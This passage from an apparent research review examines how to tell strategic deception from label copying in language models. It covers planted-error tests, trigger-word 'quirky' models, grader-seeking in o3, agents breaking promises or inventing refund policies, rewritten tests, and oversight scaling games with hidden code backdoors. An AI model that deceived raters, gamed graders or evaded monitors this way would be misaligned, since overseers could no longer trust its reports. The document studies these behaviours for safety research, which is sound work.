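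where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A margin of half a standard deviation gives a 31% chance of a flip, and a margin of two gives about 2%. Across 30 combinations of reward model and compression method, between 88.9% and 100% of the flips occurred at margins below two standard deviations. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) had earlier found the same tendency in compressed language models answering multiple-choice questions. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) made small changes to French test questions instead of to the models. In all six models tested, newly wrong answers were most common in the quarter of questions with the smallest original margins.

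Small margins explain less when a change is large. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) found that when converting models to run on phones and other devices altered a large share of their answers, it altered confident ones too. Shewale and colleagues also found many flips at three to five standard deviations when the judge was a chat model that compared two replies directly. If the conflicting goal made Yang and colleagues' students lose a large share of their correct answers, margins would predict less reliably which ones they lost.

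The argument also assumes that students take on their supervisors' uncertainty. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a theoretical reason to expect something similar. Several of them had worked on the deception study, and they used the same harmlessness dataset. They bound the difference between the student's and supervisor's calibration errors, meaning the gaps between how confident a model is and how often it is right. On a scale from 0 to 2, the difference is at most

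2√(1 − exp(−*d*))

where *d* measures how far the two models' predictions diverge. At *d* = 0.01, the bound is about 0.2, and at zero the student inherits its supervisor's calibration error exactly. Yao and colleagues do not report margins for the separate regions, however, and a student that generalises well will not match its supervisor this closely everywhere.

### Three replies from the experiments

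Yang and colleagues partly address the chance baseline. With the largest GPT-2 as supervisor, the deception score rose faster than the share of test questions that only the student knew, particularly under explicit conflict. If losses had been spread evenly across the questions, the score should have roughly tracked that share. Growth in the share therefore probably doesn't explain the whole rise, although the comparison is based on single runs of a few students.

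The result does not rule out small margins. Suppose that the supervisor does not know half the questions, and that all the losses are spread evenly across that half. If the student knows a fifth of that half, the region that only the student knows is 10% of the test set and the score is 0.2. If a stronger student knows three fifths of it, the region is 30% and the score is 0.6. The score has risen by 40 percentage points and the region by 20, without any change in how the students respond to uncertainty. But both have tripled. If the score grew by a larger factor than the region, something else must have contributed, such as stronger students losing fewer questions where the supervisor was confident.

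The losses concentrated in the same way in the preference experiments, where the supervisor supplied only its choice of reply and no probability, so a student doesn't need to see its supervisor's confidence for this to happen. Yang and colleagues infer that the student can still roughly perceive what the supervisor knows from which choices are correct. But the student never saw which choices were correct, and choices without probabilities can also produce small margins, because right and wrong labels on similar questions partly cancel out. In several of these runs, the students were also less accurate than their supervisors, which suggests that training had not reliably taught them the right answers.

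A filtering experiment provides the strongest evidence against the simple version of the small-margin argument. Yang and colleagues removed every example on which the supervisor's confidence in the correct ranking was below 0.75, so the remaining labels were all correct and confident. They ran this test only under implicit conflict because they expected the filter to remove most of the explicit conflict. Deception scores did not fall, so uncertain training labels cannot be the only source of the pattern.

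Filtering does not guarantee large margins, however, because it also removes all training examples of the kind the supervisor finds difficult, and the student has to extrapolate to them in the test. It may answer many of them correctly, but by margins so small that its answers are easily reversed. A related experiment gave uncertain labels less weight instead of removing them. The weight was |2*w* − 1|, so a label with a confidence of 0.6 counted for 0.2 and one with 0.95 counted for 0.9. This also had little effect on the scores, and it likewise reduces what the student learns about difficult questions.

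Both changes also make the strategic account less plausible. If students used the supervisor's confidence and mistakes to choose where to err, hiding that information should have made the choice harder and lowered the score. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student might instead infer the supervisor's weak areas from how many examples it supplies in each domain. This is possible, but they did not test it, and the inference would be difficult for the smaller models in the study.

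Yang and colleagues did lower the scores somewhat by having the weak model train an intermediate model, which then labelled examples for Mistral-7B. They suggest that the intermediate model could answer some questions the weak one couldn't, so Mistral had fewer opportunities to deceive. Better labels could also have given Mistral larger margins on those questions.

A more direct test would compare questions on which the no-conflict student was equally confident. For example, researchers could take the questions it ranked correctly with a confidence of about 0.60 and check whether adding the conflicting goal caused errors on a larger share of those the supervisor did not know than of those it did. If not, small margins would be enough to explain the scores. If so, the supervisor's uncertainty would matter in some other way, but researchers would still need evidence that the student was responding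 to what the supervisor would notice.

### Confident errors in the supervisor's blind spot

*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure that needs no conflicting goal. *Blind-spot deception* is the share of the strong model's errors on which it is confidently wrong while the weak model is undecided. With a tolerance of *τ* = 0.25, an error counts if the strong model gives the correct reply a probability below 0.25 and the weak model gives it a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. This excludes questions on which the weak model was also confidently wrong, which Yang and colleagues' definition of not knowing includes. It also excludes narrow errors by the strong model, so pushing its probability for the correct reply slightly below 0.5 would not be enough to produce a high score.

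The weak model was a Llama with 3 billion parameters and the strong one a Llama with 8 billion. For each of two datasets of human preferences about safety, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, the researchers used 5,000 pairs to train the weak model, had it relabel another 5,000 for the strong model, and kept 5,000 for testing. They trained the weak model either by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the preferred replies or by RLHF. They trained the strong model on the weak model's choices either by SFT or by reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which the reward model learns from an AI's preferences instead of people's. This gave four pipelines, with results averaged over three runs:

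| Dataset | Weak → strong training | Strong-model variance | Blind-spot deception | Broad deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT → SFT | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.027 |
| | SFT → RLAIF | 0.016 | 0.019 | 0.045 |
| | RLHF → SFT | 0.014 | 0.006 | 0.026 |
| | RLHF → RLAIF | 0.088 | 0.457 | 0.486 |
| HH-RLHF | SFT → SFT | 0.025 | 0.023 | 0.138 |
| | SFT → RLAIF | 0.041 | 0.162 | 0.238 |
| | RLHF → SFT | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.132 |
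| | RLHF → RLAIF | 0.050 | 0.073 | 0.300 |

*Broad deception* adds the cases in which both models were confidently wrong. The variance of the strong model's confidence had a rank correlation of 0.929 with blind-spot deception across the eight settings, and 0.893 without the extreme PKU-SafeRLHF result. Osooli and colleagues propose this variance as an early warning sign but call the evidence exploratory because there are so few settings.

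This link follows partly from the definition. A strong model can score highly only if it often assigns the correct reply a probability below 0.25, and a model whose confidence stays near 0.5 rarely does. Variance has an even higher correlation with broad deception, exactly 1, so it seems to track confident errors in general rather than errors that depend on the weak model's uncertainty. Variance does not fully determine the blind-spot score, however, since the highest score on HH-RLHF came from the pipeline with the second-highest variance. Osooli and colleagues attribute this to differences in where the weak model was unsure.

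The difference between the two deception scores measures how many confident errors the two models shared. For RLHF → RLAIF on HH-RLHF, it is 0.227, about three quarters of the broad score. Shared errors were also the majority in five of the other settings. Copying would produce shared errors, but two models from the same family may make similar mistakes without it.

In the extreme PKU-SafeRLHF result, 94% of the errors in the broad score fell where the weak model was uncertain, but the weak model was uncertain about nearly every test question. Its confidence had a standard deviation of about 0.12. If its scores were roughly normally distributed around 0.5, about 96% of all test questions would lie between 0.25 and 0.75. Most of the strong model's confident errors would then have fallen in that range whatever had caused them.

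These errors are also weak evidence of misreporting. The strong models misranked between 2,339 and 2,802 of the 5,000 test pairs, about as many as guessing would produce. Osooli and colleagues did not train a copy on correct labels to find out which answers the strong model could have known, and they present avoiding this step as a practical advantage of their method. Their confidence score also depends on the probability the model assigns to the words of each reply, and a model can assign a higher probability to a harmful reply without judging it safer. Osooli and colleagues describe the metric as a way to find high-risk failures, not as definitive proof of strategic intent.

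## Models trained to err on a trigger word, and how to tell imitation from exploitation

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) looked directly for evidence that a model knows the true answer when it gives a false one, which would distinguish a misreport from a mistake. They trained models to answer falsely whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt, then searched the models' internal activations for the true answers. They usually found them, but finding a true answer inside a model does not explain why the model gives a false one.

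### Alice's labels and Bob's labels

The researchers built 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers. They paired prompts containing the name Alice with correct labels, and prompts containing the name Bob with labels from a faulty rule. The rules are supposed to resemble plausible mistakes. Five of them are:

| Question | What decides Bob's answer |
|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | Whether the result is the true sum with its first digit raised by one |
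| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Whether it lies east of Greenwich |
| Is this review positive? | Whether it contains any of 2,000 positive words |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Whether the second contains a negative word such as "not" |
| Did this author write this book? | Whether the author's first name is right |

The model should therefore reject 42 + 35 = 77 and accept 42 + 35 = 87 when Bob's name is in the prompt. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each dataset separately, which gave them 96 "quirky" models.

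They then trained linear probes on activations from Alice's prompts and tested them on activations from Bob's, which were not in the training data. They scored each probe by AUC, which measures how well it ranked true statements above false ones. The floor was a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling was a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. The best method compares the activations produced by adding each of the two possible answers to the prompt. It recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling.

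A harder test used only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions for training and the hardest quarter of Bob's for testing. The same method still recovered 75% of the gap between the floor (an AUC of 0.53) and the ceiling (0.87), with an AUC of 0.79. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) found that probes also transfer from Alice's prompts to Bob's in Mamba, a recurrent network that compresses the text it has read into a fixed-size state, so the result is not limited to transformers, the usual design for language models.

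Alice's prompts pose the same problem as the conversations with allies in Jayabahu's experiment, because a probe could learn to read either the correct answer or the model's own. In the middle layers, probes mostly learned to read the correct answer. In later layers, some instead read what the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer at which a probe achieved at least 95% of its best improvement over chance, which they could do without using Bob's prompts.

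They also built an anomaly detector, which learned the normal pattern of probe readings from Alice's easy questions and flagged departures from it. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUC of 0.95. It did worse on three datasets where the models barely changed their answers for Bob, which suggests that it was detecting more than his name. But it flags Bob's prompts in general, even those where he and Alice agree, so it does not identify individual false answers.

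### What a model can know while answering falsely

The quirky models show that a model can retain the truth while stating a planted error. The sums dataset is weaker evidence of this because Bob's rule is defined by the true sum, so a model probably has to work out the true sum to apply it. A model can apply Bob's rule for hemispheres, reviews or pairs of sentences without knowing the right answer, yet the best method for finding the truth in the activations still recovered 92%, 92% and 86% of the gap on hard questions. The models were therefore representing truths that they did not need for Bob's answers.

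The false answers may not all be misreports. In four of the datasets, the prompt asks what Bob thinks, for example whether he thinks a city is in the Northern Hemisphere. A model that has learned Bob's odd beliefs would be answering that question truthfully. In the other datasets, his name appears as a heading or as the speaker, and the model may be completing a line in character.

Mallen and colleagues intended their models to represent any system whose training rewards untrue outputs. Their examples are a model that mimics human labelling errors, which would be imitating its raters, and one optimised to make convincing sales, which might be exploiting its customers. A truth probe could work equally well on both. The quirky models learned only to match labels, and nothing in their training depended on whether Bob believed them.

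The researchers also altered activations along the directions their probes had found, to see whether this changed the models' answers. The effects were fairly small in the middle layers, where the truth was easiest to read. This may be because disturbances accumulate through later layers, but it is still unclear how much the stored truth contributes to Bob's answers.

### Passive, conditioned and tactical deception

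Smith and colleagues borrow a classification from animal research to describe what else a model would need for its false answers to count as strategic. *Passive deception* requires no action. A stick insect's shape misleads predators, and the insect cannot stop it from doing so. *Conditioned deception* is a response to circumstances, but instinct or learned habit is enough to explain it, as when an opossum plays dead. In *tactical deception*, an animal or system acts because of the effect it expects to have on another's beliefs, as a poker player does when bluffing.

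Smith and colleagues' example of conditioned deception in AI is a model that researchers fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice, which is almost a quirky model in reverse. They think the model is probably producing a trained response to the name, not trying to make Alice believe anything. They raise the same doubt about sleeper agents. The training examples for such a model specify a cue and an output, and a model can link the two without representing anyone's beliefs.

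Training might change which answer the model treats as right when the trigger is present. If so, the model would not be stating a known falsehood. The probe results make this less likely for the quirky models, since the probes could still read the original truth in Bob's prompts. But the results do not justify reclassifying those models' deception from conditioned to tactical.

In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say that calling a false answer strategic requires evidence that the model pursues an objective, represents that misleading someone would advance it, and chooses the false answer for that reason. They imagine a model that tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical support as a treatment for anxiety. The model may lack accurate information, have learned to agree with users, or be trying to keep this user engaged. The answer is the same in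 each case, so whether to call it strategic depends on which explanation has the most support.

### Looking for intent in reasoning and activations

The most direct evidence is a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. If the model writes there that it plans to mislead someone, Smith and colleagues consider the case generally unambiguous. They think labeling a transcript deceptive on this basis is sound for the models of late 2025, which struggled to carry out complicated plans without writing them down. But treating every other transcript as honest would misclassify any deception the model did not put into words, and a detector tested on those labels might have learned only to spot talk of deceiving. Smith and colleagues expect the problem to grow if models do more reasoning internally or in a form people cannot read.

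*Thinking Out Loud* reports that in negotiations between AI agents, a monitor flagged 179 deceptions by a small Qwen seller in 100 trials, compared with 83 in the pairing of the largest Qwen models. The larger models may have lied less, or the monitor may have missed more of their lies because their reasoning was more elaborate.

Models also act on reasons they do not write down. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved partway through reinforcement learning and before any safety training. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, these versions reasoned explicitly about the *grader*, the automated process that scores outputs, in 30–32% of transcripts and took final actions aimed at it in 39–42%, so at least 7% of transcripts contain such an action without the matching reasoning. Højmark and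 colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

Activations can fill some of this gap, but they are also ambiguous. *Rift* (2026) describes a bluffing game in which a model has to invent a lie and make a user believe it. A measure of the model's internal activity perfectly separated these lies from truthful answers, even when the experimenters told it to sound natural and avoid suspicion. But the experimenters had also given the model the aim of deceiving, so the signal cannot show that a model formed such an aim on its own.

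A truth probe does not necessarily measure belief either. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that such probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, especially with plausible falsehoods that people believed in an earlier era. A second probe in the study, trained to separate what people of an era believed from what they would have considered false, pointed in a direction almost unrelated to the truth probe's. A model may therefore represent what someone else believes separately from what is true.

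Shi and colleagues expect a strategic deceiver to represent both the other party's beliefs and the value of misleading them. Finding a representation of the rater's beliefs would help rule out label copying, but a model that simulates its rater would need one too. Only a representation of the value of misleading the rater would point to exploitation, and that is much harder to find. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic went beyond reading activations and suppressed Claude Fable 5's representation of its grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the representation was affecting what the model did. But suppression would have a similar effect in a model that merely predicted the grader's verdict.

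### Trained examples and cases in the wild

Researchers could try to avoid these ambiguities by building *model organisms*, models deliberately trained to have a particular flaw. Smith and colleagues were optimistic about this when they began their project, but they now think that training a model to lie more often may simply give it more conditioned responses. Researchers could instead implant a false belief by training a model on invented documents, then study how it lies about that belief. But they would still have to check that the model holds the belief, and they couldn't do so just by asking if they had also trained it to conceal the belief.

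Prompts can be just as misleading. When Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario in which it was a secret service agent concealing a security breach, its reply included descriptions of its posture and expression, as if it were writing fiction. In another test, a user claimed to be making a biological weapon and demanded the answer to a multiple-choice question as a single letter. Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter, then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A benchmark that recorded only the letter would count this as deception, but the model was probably not trying to fool the user, since it said what it was doing.

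Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about naturally occurring cases, particularly with agents that use tools, because an agent's actions can contradict its statements. If a coding agent reports that its program works after rewriting the tests that the program failed, its edits are evidence of what it knew. But these cases have more possible explanations than a controlled experiment does, and many may be reflexes that training happened to reward. To address this, Smith and colleagues suggest placing the model in closely related situations, changing what it has reason to believe, and checking whether its behaviour changes.

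### Three changes and what each mechanism predicts

The same approach can be applied to a planted-error test. In the average-speed example, the rater accepts 12.5 metres a minute instead of the correct 12, and the model gives the same wrong answer. Label copying, rater simulation and exploitation all fit that result, but they make different predictions about what would happen if the experimenter changed the situation without retraining the model:

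| Change | Label copying | Rater simulation | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learns that the rater can check the answer | Misreports continue | Misreports stop | Misreports stop |
| A new rater has a different blind spot | The old pattern remains | Misreports move to the new blind spot | Misreports move to the new blind spot |
| Fooling the rater no longer serves the model's goal | No change | No change | Misreports fall |

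Let *p*F be the chance that the rater accepts the false answer and *p*T the chance that the rater accepts the true one. Let *g* be what acceptance is worth to the model's goal, and *c* any cost that the model attaches to lying. A simulator gives the false answer when

*p*F > *p*T

whereas an exploiting model gives it when

*g*(*p*F − *p*T) > *c*

A model that copies labels uses neither rule.

Suppose that *p*F is 0.9 and *p*T is 0.1 on round trips. If the model learns that the rater will divide the total distance by the total time, it should expect them to change to about 0.05 and 0.95. Both inequalities then fail, so a simulator and an exploiter would both switch to 12. A new rater might handle round trips correctly but think that a 20% price rise followed by a 20% cut leaves the price unchanged, when the price actually ends up 4% lower. The simulator and the exploiter would then make that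 mistake instead. The copier would keep answering 12.5 on round trips and get the prices right.

For the third change, suppose the rater's approval gets the model computing time that it can use for another task. The experimenter now grants the time whatever the verdict. The rater is as easy to fool as before, but *g* is zero, so the exploiter has no reason to lie. If *c* is also zero, it has no reason to stop either and might continue out of habit. A fall in misreports would therefore be stronger evidence for exploitation than no fall would be against it.

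The quirky models learned from labels alone to give different answers for two names, so even a model that only imitates its labels can appear to adapt to a rater whose mistakes it saw in training. The new rater must therefore be one whose labels the model has never seen, and the experimenter should describe how the rater works without giving examples of the new errors. Telling the model that the rater can check its answers could also act as a cue if similar messages accompanied correct labels in training. A comparison message of the same length, perhaps that the rater will check the spelling, would help detect this.

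Quirky models could be used to test the table. They learned by matching labels, so giving Bob a calculator should not change their answers. If it did, either the experiment would be flawed or the models would have learned more than they needed to match the labels.

### When approval is the goal

The third change works only if the model wants approval as a means to something else. If approval is itself the goal, the experimenter cannot make it worthless by changing what it leads to. With *g* fixed above zero and no penalty for lying, the exploiter's rule reduces to *p*F > *p*T, which is the simulator's rule. The two models would then choose the same answer to every question, whoever the rater is, so no choice of questions or raters could tell them apart.

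Højmark and colleagues face the same problem in defining *reward-seeking*, the degree to which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Their definition includes models that value approval for its own sake and models that use it to protect another objective, such as avoiding modification. Both kinds adjust to what a grader rewards while it is present. They could behave differently once the grader can no longer affect anything else the model cares about, because the second kind would then have no reason to satisfy the grader.

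A simulator and an approval-seeker can also behave differently if the model can influence the rater. Only the approval-seeker would gain by changing the evidence the rater sees, for instance by hiding a document that gives the right answer. This difference can't appear in experiments where the model can only choose between two fixed answers.

### Experiments that changed the rater or the incentive

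The closest published test of the second change is the main experiment by Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. The documents never describe how models behave, because a model might imitate the description.

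The researchers set the two authorities against each other because an earlier version of the experiment with only one had failed. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law favoured a certain coding style. The model adopted the style, reasoning that the leadership would want it to obey the law. A test with a new rater could fail similarly if the model treats the rater's opinion as evidence of the right answer.

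In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, then either break the promise or leave a coding task unfinished. The researchers compared an early and a late version of o3 from the same training run:

| Version of o3 | Broke promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
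| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version also responded more strongly than the early one in a second test, which involved falsifying regulatory reports. Label copying alone cannot easily explain this, since both copies of the late version had the same reinforcement learning and differed in what they had read about the grader and the leadership. The beliefs they took from that reading influenced their choices. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the late version recalled that the leadership would treat a broken promise as a failure. It predicted that the grader's tests would fail if it kept its word, and it called its own plan explicit deception.

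The table's second change alters which mistakes the grader would miss, whereas this experiment altered what the grader rewarded. The model also lied to a supervisor rather than to the grader. The experiment cannot distinguish a model that predicts the grader's verdict and acts on it from one that pursues the verdict as a means to something else. The evidence of growth during training comes from a single run.

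Højmark and colleagues' method did not always find the right result, even when they knew what it was. They trained three models, one each to please the grader, the users and the leadership. In all four coding tests, the method correctly identified whom the grader and leadership models were trained to please. For the model trained to please users, it found a slight preference for the grader over users in three of the four tests. The researchers attribute this to weak training, because the original model already leaned towards the grader. If the method failed to find a predicted change in a new model, that result would be similarly hard to interpret.

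They implanted beliefs through documents partly because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. In their examples, models treated a stated grader preference as a trap, and one chose the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that. This is a serious problem for the table's first change, because an experimenter would most naturally make that change by telling the model that the rater can check.

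*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) bears on that first change less directly. It first confirms that an AI agent knows a customer is owed a refund, then privately pressures the agent to save money, with no mention of lying. In its central example, the agent invents a policy on opened packages. The study tries the same claim on three customers, ranging from one who accepts it to one who checks the policy and rejects it. This shows how a customer's trust affects whether a lie succeeds. To test the first prediction, an experimenter would tell the agent in advance which customer it faces and compare how often it makes the claim to each. To make the third change, the experimenter would remove the pressure to save money while keeping the customer just as trusting.

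In *Thinking Out Loud*, sellers negotiated higher prices when no deception detector was monitoring them. The paper treats this as support for the idea that agents lie when they benefit from it, but price is an indirect measure of lying. A buyer who receives the detector's warnings could bargain harder even if the seller lied just as often.

Models also do not always respond to checking as a strategic cheater would. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studied AI experts selling services whose value customers could not easily judge. Of the market rules it tested, only verifiability gave the experts a reason to depart from self-interest, yet it made market outcomes worse in many conditions. In experiments with people, verifiability had either helped or made no difference. If a model keeps misreporting after a warning, it may be copying labels, or it may be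 strategizing badly.

### Whether varied raters make honesty easier

The prediction that simulators will follow their raters' mistakes assumes that they can identify those mistakes. But real raters vary, and a model often has little information about who will judge its answer or how. A simulator has to guess this, whereas an honest model doesn't need to because its answer depends only on the truth. If the raters are varied and unpredictable enough, honesty could be the easier policy to learn.

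The objection is partly right. Suppose that each label comes from a rater picked at random, and that a share *s* of the raters would get a given question wrong. An honest model matches the label with probability 1 − *s*. With two possible answers, a simulator that cannot identify the rater does best by giving whichever answer most raters would accept, so it matches with probability *s* or 1 − *s*, whichever is larger. Its advantage over the honest model is therefore

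max(0, 2*s* − 1)

A model that simulates the raters without knowing which one gave a label can match more labels than an honest model only if more than half of the raters make the same mistake. If five raters each err on a different tenth of the questions, at most one rater gets any question wrong, so both models match 90% of the labels. A simulator that knew who the rater was could match every label. Hiding the rater's identity removes that advantage, and any bias in training towards simpler solutions might then favour honesty.

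The same reasoning applies to a model that seeks approval, because *p*F and *p*T become averages over all the raters who might judge the answer. If one of five raters is fooled on a question, a false answer has a 20% chance of approval and the true answer has an 80% chance. Varied raters therefore weaken exploitation as well as simulation.

They do not help with mistakes that most raters share. If 70% of raters overlook the same contradiction, the simulator's advantage on that question is 0.4, and it needs no information about which rater is judging. Nahum and colleagues' crowd workers did share mistakes, often approving inconsistent texts unanimously. Shared mistakes are also the ones a developer is least likely to discover by comparing raters.

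It is also hard to keep the rater's identity hidden. A name was enough for the quirky models, and instructions, writing style or subject matter could give a more capable model similar clues. An experimenter could measure how much this matters by training two models on labels from the same varied raters, one with a clue to each rater's identity and one without. If only the model with clues reproduced individual raters' errors, uncertainty about the rater would be protecting against that kind of copying. But the clue could still work as a trigger, so the experimenter would need to test the model with an unfamiliar rater to find out whether it was simulating people or had just learned a separate set of answers for each clue.

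## Blind spots that no experimenter can check

An experimenter can count a false answer as a misreport only by knowing the right answer. In a planted-error test, the rater may not be able to tell which answers are right, but someone else in the experiment can. Researchers have therefore scored only blind spots that someone could check. The most worrying blind spots involve models that outperform everybody, where no person could supply the right answers.

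The OpenAI team acknowledges in a footnote to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that there will be no ground truth for tasks that superhuman models can solve but humans cannot evaluate. The team still used ground truth in its own experiments to measure results and, repeatedly, to compare methods during development. It held out its largest model and about half of its language tasks from development, which limits how closely it could have fitted its methods to the correct answers.

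Researchers can detect some false answers without an answer key. If a model calls a proof valid and later, when asked in different words, says the proof contains an error, at least one of those answers is false. The OpenAI team lists consistency among the properties that researchers might measure without ground truth. But a contradiction does not show which answer is false, and a consistency check will miss a model that gives the same false answer every time.

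### What visible cases imply about the rest

Suppose that a share *v* of the cases in a rater's blind spot are visible, and that the model misreports on a share *p* of those. Let *q* be its misreport rate on the hidden cases, which nobody can score. The overall rate is

*vp* + (1 − *v*)*q*

Since *q* could be anything from 0 to 1, the overall rate lies between *vp* and *vp* + (1 − *v*).

Suppose a blind spot contains 1,000 cases, 400 of them visible, and the model misreports on 40 of the visible ones. Then *v* is 0.4 and *p* is 0.1. The model may have misreported on none of the other 600 cases or on all of them, so the total is between 40 and 640, or 4% to 64% of the blind spot.

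Measuring *p* more precisely barely narrows this range. With 400 visible cases, sampling error in *p* is about three percentage points either way, which moves each end of the range by about one point. Even if the experimenter knew *p* exactly, the hidden cases would still leave a range 60 points wide.

Assumptions about the hidden cases can narrow it much more:

| Assumption about the hidden cases | Overall misreport rate |
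|---|---|
| None | 4% to 64% |
| The model misreports at the same rate as on visible cases | 10% |
| It misreports at least as often | 10% to 64% |
| It misreports at most three times as often | 4% to 22% |
| It knows the right answer to at most half of them | 4% to 34% |

Anyone who applies a test result directly to real use makes the "same rate" assumption. That would be reasonable if the visible cases were a random sample of the blind spot, but they are usually visible because somebody has already solved them or can check them easily. "At least as often" is plausible for a model that behaves better when people can check its answers, but it raises only the lower end of the range. Justifying the limit of three times would require evidence about the hidden cases.

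The last assumption relies on the fact that a model cannot misreport what it does not know. But experimenters usually establish what a model knows by comparing its answers with the right ones. They could instead use a probe on the hidden cases, but they would have to trust that a probe validated on visible cases still works there.

The experimenter doesn't know *v* either. They can count the questions without an answer key, but the rater may be judging some of those correctly, and identifying which ones would require the missing answers. Estimates from known errors can be far too low, as Northcutt and colleagues found with ImageNet. An experimenter who believes that *v* is 0.8 would put the overall rate between 8% and 28%. If *v* is really 0.1, the range is 1% to 91%. In a benchmark, *v* is 1 because the designers included only questions with answers, so the benchmark can't be used to estimate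 *v* in real use.

### Sandwiching

The main reply to this problem is to use raters weaker than the experimenter. The experimenter can then see the raters' blind spots, vary how much weaker they are, measure how misreporting changes, and extrapolate to models that nobody can check.

The idea comes from *sandwiching*, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from experts or anything experts have already written. They stop when they are convinced they have succeeded, and experts check the results only after that. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to make a language model give sound medical advice.

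The non-experts are in roughly the position everyone would be in with a superhuman model, except that experts can catch the non-experts' mistakes before they do any harm. The aim is to find methods that work on the first attempt, so that people could eventually use them without experts.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version on specialised exam questions from a benchmark called MMLU and on QuALITY reading questions with a five-minute limit. Participants could chat with a 52-billion-parameter model before choosing one of four answers:

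| Accuracy | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Confidence-weighted vote of people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Estimates for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Working with the model helped participants a great deal, but some of the most confident answers were still wrong. When the vote reached the highest possible confidence, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. The participants would have had no way of telling which of these answers were wrong.

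Bowman and colleagues made the task easier than in the full design. They revealed the right answer after each question, so participants never had to decide for themselves whether a strategy was working. They also excluded one of the five participants on each task because that person beat the model without help. These exclusions preserved the gap between people and the model but made it harder to see cases where the model's help was useless.

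The experiment measured accuracy and did not train a model on the participants' judgements. To study misreports, researchers could train a model on the non-experts' ratings and have experts count its false answers. The reading study by Wen and colleagues, with its three-minute limit, comes close to this. It covers one set of rating conditions, and showing how the results vary would require raters with different amounts of time or knowledge.

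### Fitting a trend to the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, fitted curves of this kind using games between language models. One model acts as an overseer and another tries to get past it. Each model receives two skill scores, one for each role, on the Elo scale used in chess. If the overseer's score is *E*ₒ and its opponent's is *E*ₑ, the overseer wins with probability

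1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ₑ − *E*ₒ)/400))

Engels and colleagues then related skill in each game to general ability. They expected skill to stay flat while a model is too weak to play, then rise in a straight line, and finally level off when further ability no longer helps. A simple counting game showed all three stages.

The slopes differed widely between tasks. In debates over questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, judges improved with general ability while debaters did not, which favors oversight. On another set of questions, neither improved much. When models hid backdoors in computer code, attackers gained more from general ability than overseers did, mainly because stronger models were better at writing backdoors that worked, not at disguising them. Engels and colleagues also estimated that a chain of increasingly capable overseers, facing a model 400 points above the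 first overseer, would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate but only 9.4% to 13.5% of the time in the other three games.

Flat stretches in a trend make extrapolation risky even within one task. Suppose an attacker's advantage in skill grows from −200 to −100 to 0 across three models, so that it wins 24%, 36% and 50% of its games. It will win 76% if its skill keeps growing at that rate for two more models, but will stay at 50% if it has just reached its upper limit. The three measured points fit both predictions. A trend with almost no misreports is no safer to extend, because the models may still be too weak to misreport successfully.

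The trend may also depend on who the raters are. Larger students repeated fewer of a small model's errors, but larger image classifiers seemed to reproduce more human errors, so an experimenter who extended the first trend to human raters could get even the direction wrong. The OpenAI team lists extrapolating across many orders of magnitude and estimating a model's errors without labels as open questions.

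### Answers already in the training data

Another threat is what the OpenAI team calls *pretraining leakage*. Its models had read a great deal of human writing, very probably including correct answers to science questions like those in SciQ, so the weak labels may only have drawn out what the models already knew. On seven language tasks, the largest models often did about as well with five worked examples in the prompt as they did after fine-tuning, which suggests that their knowledge was easy to reach. Knowledge that no human has would have to come from somewhere other than human text, such as reinforcement learning, and people might find it harder to draw out.

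Weakening the rater doesn't remove this problem, because the right answers are still in the model's training data. If leakage makes true answers easier to elicit, *p* will understate *q* whatever the size of the gap.

Leakage cannot explain every case in which a student outperforms its supervisor. The OpenAI team also used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise models built on DINO, which is pretrained on images without any category labels. The students still became much more accurate than AlexNet.

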